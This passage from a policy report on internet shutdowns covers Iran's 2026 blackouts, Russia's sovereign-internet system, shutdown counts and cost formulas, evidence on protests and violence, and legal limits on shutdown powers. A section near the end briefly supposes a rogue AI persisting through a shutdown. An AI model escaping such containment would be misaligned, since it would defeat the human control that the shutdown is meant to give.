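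The scans had a different problem. They showed an implausible rise in Iranian addresses, with more than three times as many after each shutdown as before the first. About 89% of these addresses gave an empty reply to one particular kind of query. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected blocks and got a reply from about 93% of them at four of their five locations. The replies were identical byte for byte, and most of the addresses that can't belong to an individual machine replied too. The researchers concluded that equipment at the gateway was generating the replies and that around 3 million of the apparent machines did not exist.

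These false replies had also increased during the shutdown. The number of visible addresses rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May. The scans alone would have suggested a gradual recovery, but the probes showed none.

Using different data, Aceto and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about January. About 98% of the address space under IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system, kept its routes, while responses to probes fell to around 3%. But they found an early sign in BGP. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, nearly five hours before most traffic began to fall, TIC started withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer system. IPv6 carried less than 1% of traffic into Iran, so ordinary users were unlikely to notice.

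Discarding traffic probably suits the government better than withdrawing routes. A withdrawn route cuts off every address in the block, while a filter at the gateway can still let through addresses on an allowlist.

### What stayed reachable, and for whom

In late March and early April 2026, around 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian addresses remained visible in the scans, about 1% of the normal number. The most persistent belonged mainly to infrastructure: the core of the mobile operator MCCI, hosting companies, the state backbone and TIC's gateway. Hardly any belonged to universities. Tehran and Sharif universities each had no visible addresses on at least 12 of the 14 days Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka examined.

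Some of the networks that appeared to stay online had never been behind the gateway. Foreign networks reached ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, through sites outside the country about 98% of the time, and four other networks ran entirely through foreign connections. Their visibility from abroad does not show whether people in Iran could use them. Measurements of this kind also cannot cover the domestic network, so what is known about its performance comes from users, journalists and officials.

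Inside Iran, access depended on status. Senior officials and some others had "white SIM" cards with access to the global internet. During the blackout, telecom companies introduced "Internet Pro" for business owners, at many times the usual rate for data. Under pressure, the government gave access to some other professions. Many Iranians called this a class-based internet, and a few refused to use it on principle. In its 2026 report, the American non-profit Freedom House described a "two-tier" system and scored Iran 9 out of 100 for internet freedom, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*.

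Iran's tiered internet access may outlast the war. UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* reports that the authorities are considering giving groups such as researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs secure international access during future restrictions. This would make a long disconnection easier to sustain, because it would do less harm to the people whose work the state most needs.

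Satellite internet works against these preparations. Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warned that Starlink could end the state's ability to control cyberspace, and that in the next crisis "we may be forced to cut electricity" (Gulf News, *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook*). His warning may be exaggerated, since the authorities can jam satellite terminals and arrest their owners. Cutting the power would also take down the domestic network, defeating much of the purpose of building it.

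### How far service returned

President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the government to restore access in late May, against opposition from hardliners and the Revolutionary Guards. NetBlocks's estimate of how many devices could connect rose from 34% of normal on the afternoon of 26 May to 86% by that evening. The next day, Kentik's measure of how much data was moving stood at only about 40%. A phone that could connect but couldn't open YouTube or Instagram would count fully towards NetBlocks's figure but very little towards Kentik's.

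The blackout ended in May, but Iran did not go back to the internet it had before January. VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* reports that a court halted the restoration order after complaints, though Iranians remained online. Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026) reports that in late June users said speeds had fallen further and Instagram and TikTok were extremely difficult to reach. The government later confirmed that it was sometimes slowing connections on purpose, citing wartime conditions. In November, Aghamiri said restrictions would continue to protect the population's "psychological security".

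### Russia's 2019 law

Russia started with thousands of internet operators and many links across its borders, so no single company could disconnect the country as TIC can disconnect Iran.

President Vladimir Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law in May 2019, and most of it took effect that November. It requires operators to install equipment called "technical means of countering threats", known by its Russian initials, TSPU. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies the equipment and controls it remotely. Operators must also report their routing and cross-border lines to the regulator, use exchange points on a state register, and take part in exercises. A national DNS is meant to keep Russian domain names working if foreign DNS servers become unreachable. If the authorities decide that the network faces a threat, Roskomnadzor can manage it centrally and tell operators how to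 route their traffic.

TSPU devices inspect traffic and can block or slow it. In 2022 a team led by Diwen Xue of the University of Michigan identified more than a million Russian internet addresses behind such devices, across 650 networks. About 70% were within two network steps of the device. Russia therefore does much of its filtering close to users, while Iran does most of it at the border.

This partly solves the problem of getting many companies to obey, because Roskomnadzor can change the rules itself once the equipment is in place. But it still has to install and maintain devices in hundreds of networks, and any gaps leave traffic outside its control. Central control can also spread mistakes quickly. When Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow Twitter in March 2021, its rule applied to any domain name containing "t.co", Twitter's short web address. Microsoft.com and reddit.com were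 among the domains affected.

The law's sponsors presented it as a defence, arguing that Russia must be able to keep its internet running if someone abroad cut it off. Their explanatory note cited the "aggressive" character of the US cyber strategy published in September 2018. Events in 2022 give their argument some support. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers. Ukraine's government also asked ICANN, which coordinates the global DNS, to revoke Russia's national domains.

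However, ICANN refused, and Russia stayed connected through other carriers. The feared cutoff did not happen even when relations were about as bad as they could be short of direct war. Roskomnadzor has routinely used the equipment to restrict Russians' access to foreign platforms. The same devices can serve both purposes, so the government may sincerely want the system for defense even if defense is only a small part of what it does.

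### Russian tests, mobile cuts and allowlists

Russian government rules call for exercises at least once a year. Officials said a test in December 2019 had gone well but offered little that outsiders could check. In summer 2021 the Russian business outlet RBC reported that the large operators had taken part in tests that included physically disconnecting the Russian part of the internet, though it wasn't clear for how long. During another test one night in July 2023, some Russian services had problems, including the national railway company's website. Such problems can happen when domestic websites depend on foreign systems in ways their owners haven't noticed.

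In the most demanding publicly known test, in December 2024, users in the Russian regions of Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services, and some Russian ones, for about a day. None of these tests shows how Russia would cope with weeks of national disconnection.

Since May 2025 Russian authorities have relied more on a cruder method, switching off mobile internet in a city or region. They say this stops Ukrainian drones from using mobile networks for navigation and control. That explanation is plausible in some cases, since Ukraine reportedly controlled drones over Russian mobile networks when it attacked several airfields in June 2025. It is less persuasive for long shutdowns far from any known attack. The Russian monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 local mobile shutdowns in July 2025 alone. Home broadband usually kept working, as it did during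 Iran's 2022 internet curfews.

The many mobile internet cuts made daily life difficult, and in September 2025 Russia's digital ministry published an allowlist of services that would stay available during cuts. It included the government services portal, the social network VK, Yandex, large online shops and Max, a messaging app the state promotes. The ministry has since added others, including banks. In March 2026 mobile cuts reached central Moscow, and the Kremlin again cited security.

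An allowlist like this works only if the services on it can run inside the country. Russia has an advantage because it already had large domestic companies for search, social media, shopping and maps, and its own card payment system. Iran has tried, with less success, to move people from the foreign services they had chosen to domestic replacements.

### What a domestic network changes

Iran's record suggests that a domestic network affects how long a disconnection can last more than how quickly it can begin. Egypt's government cut the country off quickly with almost no preparation, but restored service within a week. Iran's domestic network was less developed in 2019, and that year's shutdown lasted about six days. In January 2026 the authorities cut domestic services too, and foreign links began to return in some form within weeks. Banking, deliveries and local messaging kept running during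 the longer, three-month blackout.

These cases differ in other ways. The longest blackout happened during a war, when a government may accept losses it would refuse in peacetime, and officials admitted that the cut was worsening the economic crisis. The domestic network made the disconnection bearable for the state, which could still collect payments, run its offices and give its own people a connection, but it was much harder on everyone who worked or had family abroad.

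No government could build a domestic network that works without the global internet after an emergency had begun. Iran's was still below target in late 2026, ten years after its launch. Russia has had a sovereign internet law since 2019 and has some of the world's strongest domestic internet companies, but it has not yet shown that it can run for even a week without the global internet.

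## What have shutdowns cost, and have they worked?

Researchers agree that governments are shutting down the internet more often, but their counts differ widely because they define a single shutdown differently.

### What the yearly counts include

Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition, a campaign of more than 366 organisations, counted 313 shutdowns in 2025, the most since Access Now began tracking them in 2016. Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place, often to control the flow of information. The disruption must last more than an hour, and the researchers must be able to trace it to someone's deliberate act. Orders to carriers count, as do airstrikes on civilian infrastructure that take the network down.

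Each entry in the dataset roughly represents one decision by someone in authority, regardless of how long the shutdown lasts, so a two-hour cut and Iran's 88-day blackout count as one entry each. Iraq has six entries for exam shutdowns in 2025, but Rosson and Anthonio report that these involved 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. A government that sets one policy for the whole exam season therefore gets a lower count than one that makes a new decision on each day of a protest.

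Counts of Russia's shutdowns in 2025 vary widely depending on the counting method. Access Now lists 19, including cyberattacks by Ukrainian hackers on two internet providers. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by the VPN review site Top10VPN, lists 57 after merging similar outages that happened at the same time. (People use VPNs, or virtual private networks, to get around blocks.) Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 local mobile cuts in July alone.

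Wars and protests were the most common triggers in Access Now's data. Elections accounted for 12 shutdowns, six of which were also responses to protests, and exams for 11. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65. The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026) notes that this was India's lowest total since 2017, though it still accounts for 920 of the 2,102 shutdowns recorded worldwide since 2016. Indian law requires officials to publish their shutdown orders, which makes the country's shutdowns much easier to find. Access Now thinks Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of undocumented local shutdowns.

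The Internet Society (2026) ranks China first for 2019–2025 when it counts days instead of decisions, because of one very long shutdown. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date are increasing each year. Seventy-five shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026. One was on Annobón, an island province of Equatorial Guinea that the government disconnected in July 2024 after protests there.

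### Harm to the people cut off

Most of the evidence on emergency care is testimony. An activist in Myanmar told Access Now that when someone falls ill during a shutdown, the village has to send someone by motorbike over dangerous roads to ask for help. When the authorities in the Democratic Republic of Congo cut off the city of Goma in January 2025, a UN humanitarian official said the aid response was "severely hindered". A 2022 report by the UN human rights office, which allAfrica (2026) summarises, describes shutdowns that prevent hospitals from contacting doctors in emergencies.

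These accounts make it very likely that shutdowns delay care, but none includes an estimate of how many people died as a result. Such an estimate would be hard to make in Goma, where fighting killed more than 700 people around the same time. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar near towns the junta was bombing, an aid worker said residents ran for shelter whenever the phone signal dropped, because they had learned that an airstrike usually followed.

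The effects on wages are clearer, especially in Iran. Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission at Iran's Chamber of Commerce, warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses could lose their jobs, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. Few had insurance. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported 70 days into the shutdown that business owners expected mass layoffs and closures, and *The price of access* describes layoffs already under way in software, marketing and finance. The Associated Press found that some small businesses had lost up to 90% of their income.

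Most of these people could still pay for things over the domestic network, but many had lost their customers. A spokesman for Iran's shopkeepers' guilds objected that giving only businesses access to the global internet made little sense while their customers were offline. The blocking methods also cause some of the damage. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* explains that when the authorities block VPNs and encrypted web connections, they can also break company payment systems, login checks and email.

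Shutdowns also cut families off from each other. An Iranian living in Sweden told Access Now about spending several days during the June 2025 shutdown without knowing whether relatives in Iran were alive. Two shutdowns in close succession made this much worse in 2026. Iranians had meaningful access to the global internet on no more than 25 to 30 of the year's first 118 days, according to the advocacy group NIAC (2026).

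Shutdowns also make killings by security forces harder to report. By 12 February 2026, five weeks after Iran's nationwide shutdown began, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths in the country's unrest and was still investigating more than 11,730 other cases. In Tanzania, security forces fired on people during a five-day blackout around the October 2025 election. An activist told Access Now that thousands were shot and killed. Witnesses filmed the violence, and activists got the footage out in small batches during the blackout.

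Access Now linked 70 shutdowns in 2025 to grave human rights abuses, including murder, torture and apparent war crimes. It counts a shutdown as linked whenever an abuse happened in the same area and period, so the figure doesn't show that the shutdowns caused the abuses or that governments ordered the shutdowns to hide them.

### How researchers estimate the cost

Most published estimates use a method that Darrell West set out for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016). He took the share of a country's economy that depends on the internet and assumed that the country loses this share for as long as the shutdown lasts. In its simplest form:

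daily loss = annual GDP × internet-dependent share ÷ 365

If 5% of a hypothetical country's $400 billion GDP depends on the internet, that share is worth $20 billion a year, and a complete shutdown would cost about $55 million a day. A cut as long as Egypt's in 2011 would cost about $300 million, and an 88-day cut about $4.8 billion, or 1.2% of a year's GDP. If the government cut off only a region that produces a fifth of GDP, the loss would be about $11 million a day.

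The monitoring group NetBlocks turned this approach into an online calculator, the COST tool, which uses data from the World Bank, the UN's telecommunications agency and two statistical offices. Top10VPN's yearly totals are the most widely available series. They are calculated with the NetBlocks tool for most countries and a separate model for sub-Saharan Africa.

| Year | Shutdowns | Hours | Estimated cost | Highest national cost |
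|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 19,207 | $8.07 billion | Iraq, $2.3 billion |
| 2020 | 93 | 27,165 | $4.01 billion | India, $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | 51 | 34,595 | $5.62 billion | Myanmar, $2.8 billion |
| 2022 | 114 | 46,788 | $24.61 billion | Russia, $21.59 billion |
| 2023 | 196 | 58,807 | $9.13 billion | Russia, $4.02 billion |
| 2024 | 167 | 70,451 | $7.69 billion | Pakistan, $1.62 billion |
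| 2025 | 212 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion | Russia, $11.9 billion |

Shutdown hours rise every year but their estimated cost doesn't, mainly because of Russia. Without Russia, the 2022 total would be only about $3 billion. Russia has a large economy, so how Top10VPN classifies a restriction there can change the world total by billions. In 2025, for example, Russian authorities let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign web pages load. Top10VPN treated this as an outage of the affected services and put its cost at $3.73 billion, nearly a fifth of the year's global total, though it calls the figure a high-level approximation.

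For Iran there are several estimates, and they look remarkably consistent.

| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry, January 2026 | $32–38 million, depending on the exchange rate | Digital economy, including side effects |
| Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking project | About $40 million | Digital economy |
| NetBlocks | About $37 million | Direct losses |
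| Afshin Kolahi, Chamber of Commerce | $30–40 million | Direct losses |
| Afshin Kolahi, Chamber of Commerce | $70–80 million | Direct and indirect losses |

ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) sets out Factnameh's calculation, which multiplies Iran's GDP of $371.2 billion by 4%, an official's figure for the digital economy's share, and divides the result by the days in a year. NetBlocks uses a similar method. The ministry did not publish its calculation, and Kolahi was citing other people's estimates. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all rely on much the same assumption about that 4%.

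NetBlocks estimated that the 88-day blackout cost about $3.29 billion in total, or 0.9% of a year's GDP. At the same rate, the January shutdown would add about $750 million. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, multiplied Kolahi's higher daily figure by 88 and got between $6.16 billion and $7.04 billion.

### What the estimates leave out, and where they may be too high

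The formula treats the internet-dependent part of the economy as completely lost and the rest as unaffected. Both assumptions are wrong. The first makes the estimated cost too high, and the second makes it too low.

An advertising executive in Iran said that more than 90% of online publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue. Some of that loss would spread to their suppliers and staff, but the simple formula excludes these effects. It also excludes losses after the connection returns, although a business that closed during the shutdown may never reopen. ASL19 also includes lost investment and the emigration of skilled workers among the costs, but no one has measured either well. Kolahi's estimate of indirect losses is about as large as his estimate of direct ones, but ASL19 found no documented basis for a precise figure.

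The formula can also overstate losses. A customer who can't order a sofa on Tuesday may buy it the following week, so the seller loses only time and perhaps some interest, but the formula counts the whole sale as lost. This probably matters most for short shutdowns, since people can postpone a purchase for a day more easily than for three months. Domestic networks also make the formula less accurate, because the digital businesses that run on them can keep trading.

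NetBlocks also seems to have used the same daily loss estimate throughout. The total in Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) works out at $37.5 million a day, and the final total at $37.4 million. For the January shutdown, Fox News reported $1.56 million an hour, which is the same daily rate. Over those months some companies paid to get back online, others failed, and the country went to war. The actual daily loss must have changed, so the final total is best read as a rough indication of scale.

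The formula also compares a shutdown with a normal day, which is a problem in wartime. Many Iranian businesses would have lost money in March 2026 even with a perfect connection.

In the $400 billion example, if people make up half of the lost business later, the loss falls from $55 million a day to about $27 million. If they make up none of it, and indirect losses equal direct ones, the loss rises to $110 million. Estimates of shutdown costs seem to be uncertain by about this much, a factor of four.

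The NetBlocks estimate comes to roughly 40 US cents per person per day across Iran's population of about 90 million. That average is misleading, because a pensioner may have lost no income while someone who sold clothes on Instagram lost nearly all of it.

### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

Kolahi asked the officials at the April meeting what cost-benefit analysis they had done before cutting the connection. RFE/RL does not report an answer. Outside researchers have tried to measure the benefits, mostly by studying whether protests shrink or become less violent.

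In his working paper *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared how protests in India developed with and without a shutdown. (A bandh is a general strike.) He combined records of shutdowns in Indian states during 2016 with daily data on peaceful and violent protests. Violent protest tended to increase under a shutdown, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear.

His explanation is that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot by a crowd that is already angry. March organisers have to agree on a route, tell people when to come and keep them disciplined, which is much harder when the phones stop working.

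The main objection is that governments don't order shutdowns at random. If officials cut the internet when they expect a riot, violence will often follow even if the cut prevented some of it. Tracking protests day by day reduces this problem by accounting for how each one was already developing, but it can't remove it, because officials may know things that aren't in the data. The study also covers only one year in India, where most shutdowns are local.

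*Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour's study of Egypt's 2011 shutdown, found that protests in Cairo spread to more places once the connections went down. He suggests that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves, and that local groups began acting without waiting for the protesters in Tahrir Square. But organisers had already called for large protests after Friday prayers on the day the shutdown began, so some of the spread might have happened anyway.

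In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo found no consistent drop in protest during shutdowns in several African countries. Demonstrations often continued through a shutdown, and some escalated.

More recently, Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms for failing to register, though it did not shut down the whole internet. The ban, imposed on 4 September 2025, set off mass protests, which soon turned to corruption and the economy. The government lifted the ban four days later, and the prime minister resigned within days. More than 75 people reportedly died. Because the ban itself started the protests, this case is weak evidence of what happens when a government cuts the internet during an existing protest.

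Iran's January 2026 shutdown also can't settle whether shutdowns suppress protests, because security forces killed thousands of people in the same weeks. Nobody could separate the shutdown's effect on the protests from the effect of the killings.

### Shutdowns and killings in Syria

A government may shut down the internet for reasons other than shrinking protests. Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compared the days of nationwide internet outages early in the Syrian civil war with records of people killed by government forces. It found significantly more killings around the outages, particularly where the army was fighting armed opponents.

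One explanation is that the government cut the internet to hide the killings. Gohdes tested this by estimating how many deaths the monitoring groups had missed. The groups kept separate lists of victims, and the overlap between the lists roughly indicates how complete they are. Suppose two groups work independently and each records 100 deaths. If 50 names appear on both lists, each group has found half of the deaths the other recorded, so the true total is probably around 200. If only 20 names appear on both, the total is probably around 500. Gohdes used a more elaborate version of this method, with more lists.

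She found no sign that a larger share of deaths went unrecorded during outages. She concluded that the government was using the cuts as part of its military operations, to make it harder for opponents to coordinate and respond.

This doesn't fit easily with the common claim that shutdowns conceal atrocities, but both may be partly right. Gohdes measured whether a death ever reached a list. A shutdown can delay news of a death by weeks, while foreign governments are deciding how to respond, even if the death is eventually recorded. In Tanzania the recordings survived and became important evidence after the blackout. Syria also had monitoring groups with experience, which other countries may lack.

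In a second study, *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes compared Syrian regions with different levels of internet access. She used software to sort descriptions of killings into targeted ones, in which government forces had apparently picked out a particular person, and untargeted ones, such as shelling. A larger share of the killings was targeted in regions with more access. She argues this is because the government was watching what people did online, and when it cut them off it also lost information about whom to look for.

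These are correlations from a single civil war. A government planning an offensive might cut the internet and intensify its shelling at the same time, so the cut may not have caused the shelling. The studies give strong reason to be suspicious when an army at war disconnects a region, but they don't show that cutting the internet makes a government more violent in general.

### Evidence in governments' favour

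The best evidence that losing a connection can prevent violence comes from Germany, where nobody ordered a shutdown. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link largely disappeared during Facebook or local internet outages.

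The outages were accidental, so they avoid the main problem with the Indian data, which is that officials choose when to cut access. The result supports the claim that online material can contribute to violence and that an interruption can weaken the effect. But the outages were short, Germany had a functioning police force, and residents had no reason to blame the government for silencing them. A deliberate cut during a riot might provoke a reaction that an accidental one doesn't.

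Studies disagree on whether mobile coverage increases violence. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) found that African areas with mobile coverage were more likely to have organised violence, which fits the argument that armed groups use phones to coordinate. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015) found that insurgent attacks in Iraq fell as coverage expanded, perhaps because residents could inform on the insurgents more safely. Both studies examined networks that stayed in place, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a government suddenly shuts one down.

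Cutting the internet to stop a rumour also stops journalists and officials from correcting it online, a problem UNESCO raised in its January 2026 statement. Whether the rumour or the correction spreads faster by word of mouth probably depends on the place.

Exam shutdowns are a simpler case. If students share answers by phone during a three-hour exam, cutting the network for those three hours should stop most of this, but it won't help if someone sold the paper the night before. Neither Access Now nor Top10VPN, both of which oppose the practice, cites a measurement of cheating with and without a shutdown, and governments have offered little evidence that the shutdowns work. Top10VPN estimates that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million in 2025.

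Governments can get some of the same benefit with much less disruption. In 2025 Jordan blocked only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time and only on a few cell towers near exam centres. Top10VPN thought the effect too small to include in its cost estimate. It also reports that Algeria seemed to have no exam shutdown that year, but Rosson and Anthonio say Algeria blocked messaging apps. Both could be right if the blocks were too limited for Top10VPN to notice or count.

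In 2025 Thailand tried to stop organised crime by twice cutting internet, phone and electricity supplies to areas just across the border in Myanmar, where scam centres were operating. The scammers switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity at a large markup to local residents, most of whom couldn't afford their own way around the cuts.

### How far this applies to other emergencies

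These studies measure how people behave when they lose their connections. Protesters may get angry, go out to look for news or change their tactics, and those reactions are much of the reason shutdowns so often fail to calm a protest. A computer virus or a rogue AI would not react to losing a connection in the same way. A shutdown's effect on it would depend on which machines it could still reach, and we can't learn that from data on Indian riots. So the disappointing record on protests is weak evidence that a shutdown would fail in a technical emergency, and the German result is equally weak evidence that one would succeed.

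The evidence on harm applies much more directly. A clinic that can't reach a doctor has the same problem whatever the government's reason for cutting the connection, and people who can't get reliable news during a frightening event may well panic. Thailand's experience also shows that a determined target with money and satellite equipment can stay online after ordinary connections are gone.

The cost estimates are harder to apply. Iran's figures come from an economy that officials say is only about 4% digital, where banks and delivery companies could use a domestic network. A country whose hospitals, payment systems and food distribution depend on computers abroad could lose far more than its digital sector's output in the first few days. The Brookings formula would leave out most of that loss because it assumes the rest of the economy carries on as usual.

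## Who may lawfully order a shutdown, and how could the power be abused?

Most governments that order shutdowns are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which limits when they may do so. Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and pass on information across borders. A government may restrict that freedom only if it can show that the restriction passes a four-part test.

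### The human rights test

A government must act under a law that is public and precise enough for people to know what to expect. A law that mentions national security without saying when officials may cut the internet is probably too vague to meet this requirement of legality. The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order, and be necessary for that aim, meaning nothing less intrusive would work. It must be proportionate, so its harm can't outweigh its benefit. OHCHR's *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office, adds that the state bears the burden of proof.

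Suppose rioters in one city are organising through a messaging app, and the government cuts mobile internet across the country for a week. Stopping a riot is a legitimate aim, and a law may allow the cut. But the shutdown probably fails the necessity test, because the government could have blocked the app or cut service in that city for one night. It probably fails the proportionality test too, because millions of people far from the riot lose their connection.

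OHCHR concludes that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified", but accepts that a targeted shutdown of one service might be justifiable as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances. For governments that go ahead anyway, it lists six requirements: a clear public law, necessity, proportionality, prior approval from a court or another independent body, advance notice to the public and the providers, and a way for the people affected to seek redress.

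The word "never" is debatable. A proportionality test compares the harm of a measure with the threat it addresses, so a large enough threat could in principle justify almost anything that would stop it. The covenant also lets governments suspend some rights, including free expression, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, though only as far as the emergency strictly requires. OHCHR grants that human rights law doesn't entirely rule out restrictions on communications. It seems to favor an absolute rule mostly for a practical reason, because governments almost always exceeded the legal limits in the shutdowns it reviewed. That record is a good reason to distrust the next government that claims an exception, but it doesn't prove that no exception could exist. Courts also give weight to the office's view but aren't bound by it.

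Some governments justify shutdowns by citing the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. Articles 34 and 35 of this treaty allow member states to cut off private communications that endanger their security and to suspend international service. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) replies that governments must read these articles together with their human rights obligations, and suggests that member states rewrite the articles.

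### India's Supreme Court and the Kashmir shutdown

In August 2019, Indian authorities cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as the national government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown. The Supreme Court of India (2020) decided her case, *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, on 10 January 2020, more than five months after the shutdown began.

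Under India's 2017 rules, the top official in the national or state home ministry normally decided whether to order a shutdown. In "unavoidable" circumstances a slightly less senior official could act, but the order lapsed if the ministry's top official didn't confirm it within 24 hours. A committee of three senior officials then had five working days to check whether the order was lawful.

The judges held that the constitution protects speech and business carried on over the internet, and that officials must choose the least restrictive measure available. They banned indefinite suspensions and told the review committees to re-examine each order every seven working days. Although the rules didn't mention publication, the judges required the authorities to publish every order, because people can't challenge an order they haven't seen. They rejected the government's argument that it lacked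 the technology to block only some services, saying that accepting this would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time.

But the court did not restore the connection. The authorities had given it only eight orders, and the judges said they couldn't tell which orders were still in force and couldn't ignore the possible danger to public safety. They told the officials to review the orders themselves. Failing to produce its paperwork therefore seems to have helped the government keep the shutdown going. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, 2020) calls the case a missed opportunity because the ruling set out good principles but gave no immediate relief to 12.5 million people.

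The authorities later restored mobile internet at 2G speeds, too slow for most modern services. When petitioners asked for 4G during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court of India (2020) again left the decision to a committee of officials. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court’s refusal to lift internet restrictions* argues that this failed to protect residents' rights to health and education. Kashmir got 4G back in February 2021, after 550 days without it, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*.

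Officials elsewhere in India often ignored the duty to publish shutdown orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites a count of 127 shutdowns in 18 states between January 2020 and December 2022. Eleven of those states did not publish their orders. Residents can file a freedom-of-information request, but officials have up to 30 days to answer, and by then the shutdown has usually ended.

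Publishing shutdown orders seems to help curb abuse. In 2022 West Bengal's government suspended internet access to stop cheating in school exams, and released its order only after somebody sued. Once the High Court could read the government's reasons, it found the shutdown disproportionate and stayed the order.

India's government wrote some of the court's requirements into new rules that took effect on 22 November 2024. Officials must now publish each order with its reasons, area and duration, and no order may last more than 15 days (Agrawal, 2024, *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*). Committees of other officials review the orders. The Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, in *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*, proposed adding retired judges to these committees and having courts automatically review any shutdown longer than 24 hours.

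SFLC.in's *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act* finds that states still do not consistently follow the new rules. India's relatively low number of shutdowns in 2025 may be partly due to the ruling and the rules, but it also depends on how many protests and riots there were that year.

### The West African court and Togo

In September 2017, during protests against the president's long rule, Togo's government cut off internet access. Seven organisations and a journalist challenged the shutdown in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The government said that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared a civil war.

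In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court of Justice held that internet access, though not strictly a fundamental right, deserves legal protection because people need it to exercise free expression. The court accepted that national security can justify restricting rights, but it ruled against Togo because the government could not point to any law that allowed the shutdown. It ordered the government to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about €3,050), prevent a recurrence, and pass laws that would meet its human rights obligations.

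The judges did not consider necessity or proportionality, because the government had already failed the test's legality requirement. Another government could therefore get around the ruling by passing a shutdown law before it acts, though it would still have to defend the shutdown on the rest of the test. The applicants had anticipated this and asked the court to condemn a draft law that they said would let Togo's government cut the internet at will, but the court refused.

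The awards were also a weak deterrent. All eight together came to about €24,400, while the applicants estimated that the shutdown cost Togo's economy $1.8 million.

Togo's government restricted access again in June 2025, when protests broke out over constitutional changes. Access Now's *#KeepItOn* reports measurements showing that at least three mobile networks blocked WhatsApp, Facebook, Signal and Telegram from 26 June. Blocking particular platforms is a narrower measure than the one in 2017, but it hardly suggests that the government took the court's order seriously. The authorities and the two main operators hadn't commented when The Guardian Nigeria's *Consumer groups in Togo decry internet restrictions after protests* appeared.

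The same court ruled against Senegal in May 2025 over shutdowns in June and July 2023 (Internet Society, *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*, 2025). Almost two years on, the court could establish that the shutdowns were illegal, but it was too late to reconnect anyone. Courts have sometimes acted faster, as in January 2019, when Zimbabwe's High Court ordered the government to restore service about a week after a shutdown began. The court found that the minister who ordered the shutdown had no power to do so. OHCHR also notes that higher courts in Pakistan and Indonesia reversed rulings against shutdowns.

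### Section 706 in the United States

In the United States, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close communications facilities, under different conditions for radio and for wire. The text is in *Title 47—Telecommunications* of the U.S. Code.

The president can close any radio station if he considers this necessary for national security or defence. He must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster", or some other national emergency, or else be acting to preserve American neutrality. Mobile phone masts, Wi-Fi and satellite links all use radio, so this lower threshold may now cover the equipment most people use to go online.

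The power over wire communication applies only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added it in January 1942, just after the country entered the Second World War, because a similar power from the First World War had lapsed, according to the committee report to Congress. The act's definition of wire communication includes cables, so it probably covers broadband and the fibre backbone. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if both houses of Congress vote to end it. Such a vote may no longer be valid, because the Supreme Court ruled in another case in 1983 that Congress can't overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president.

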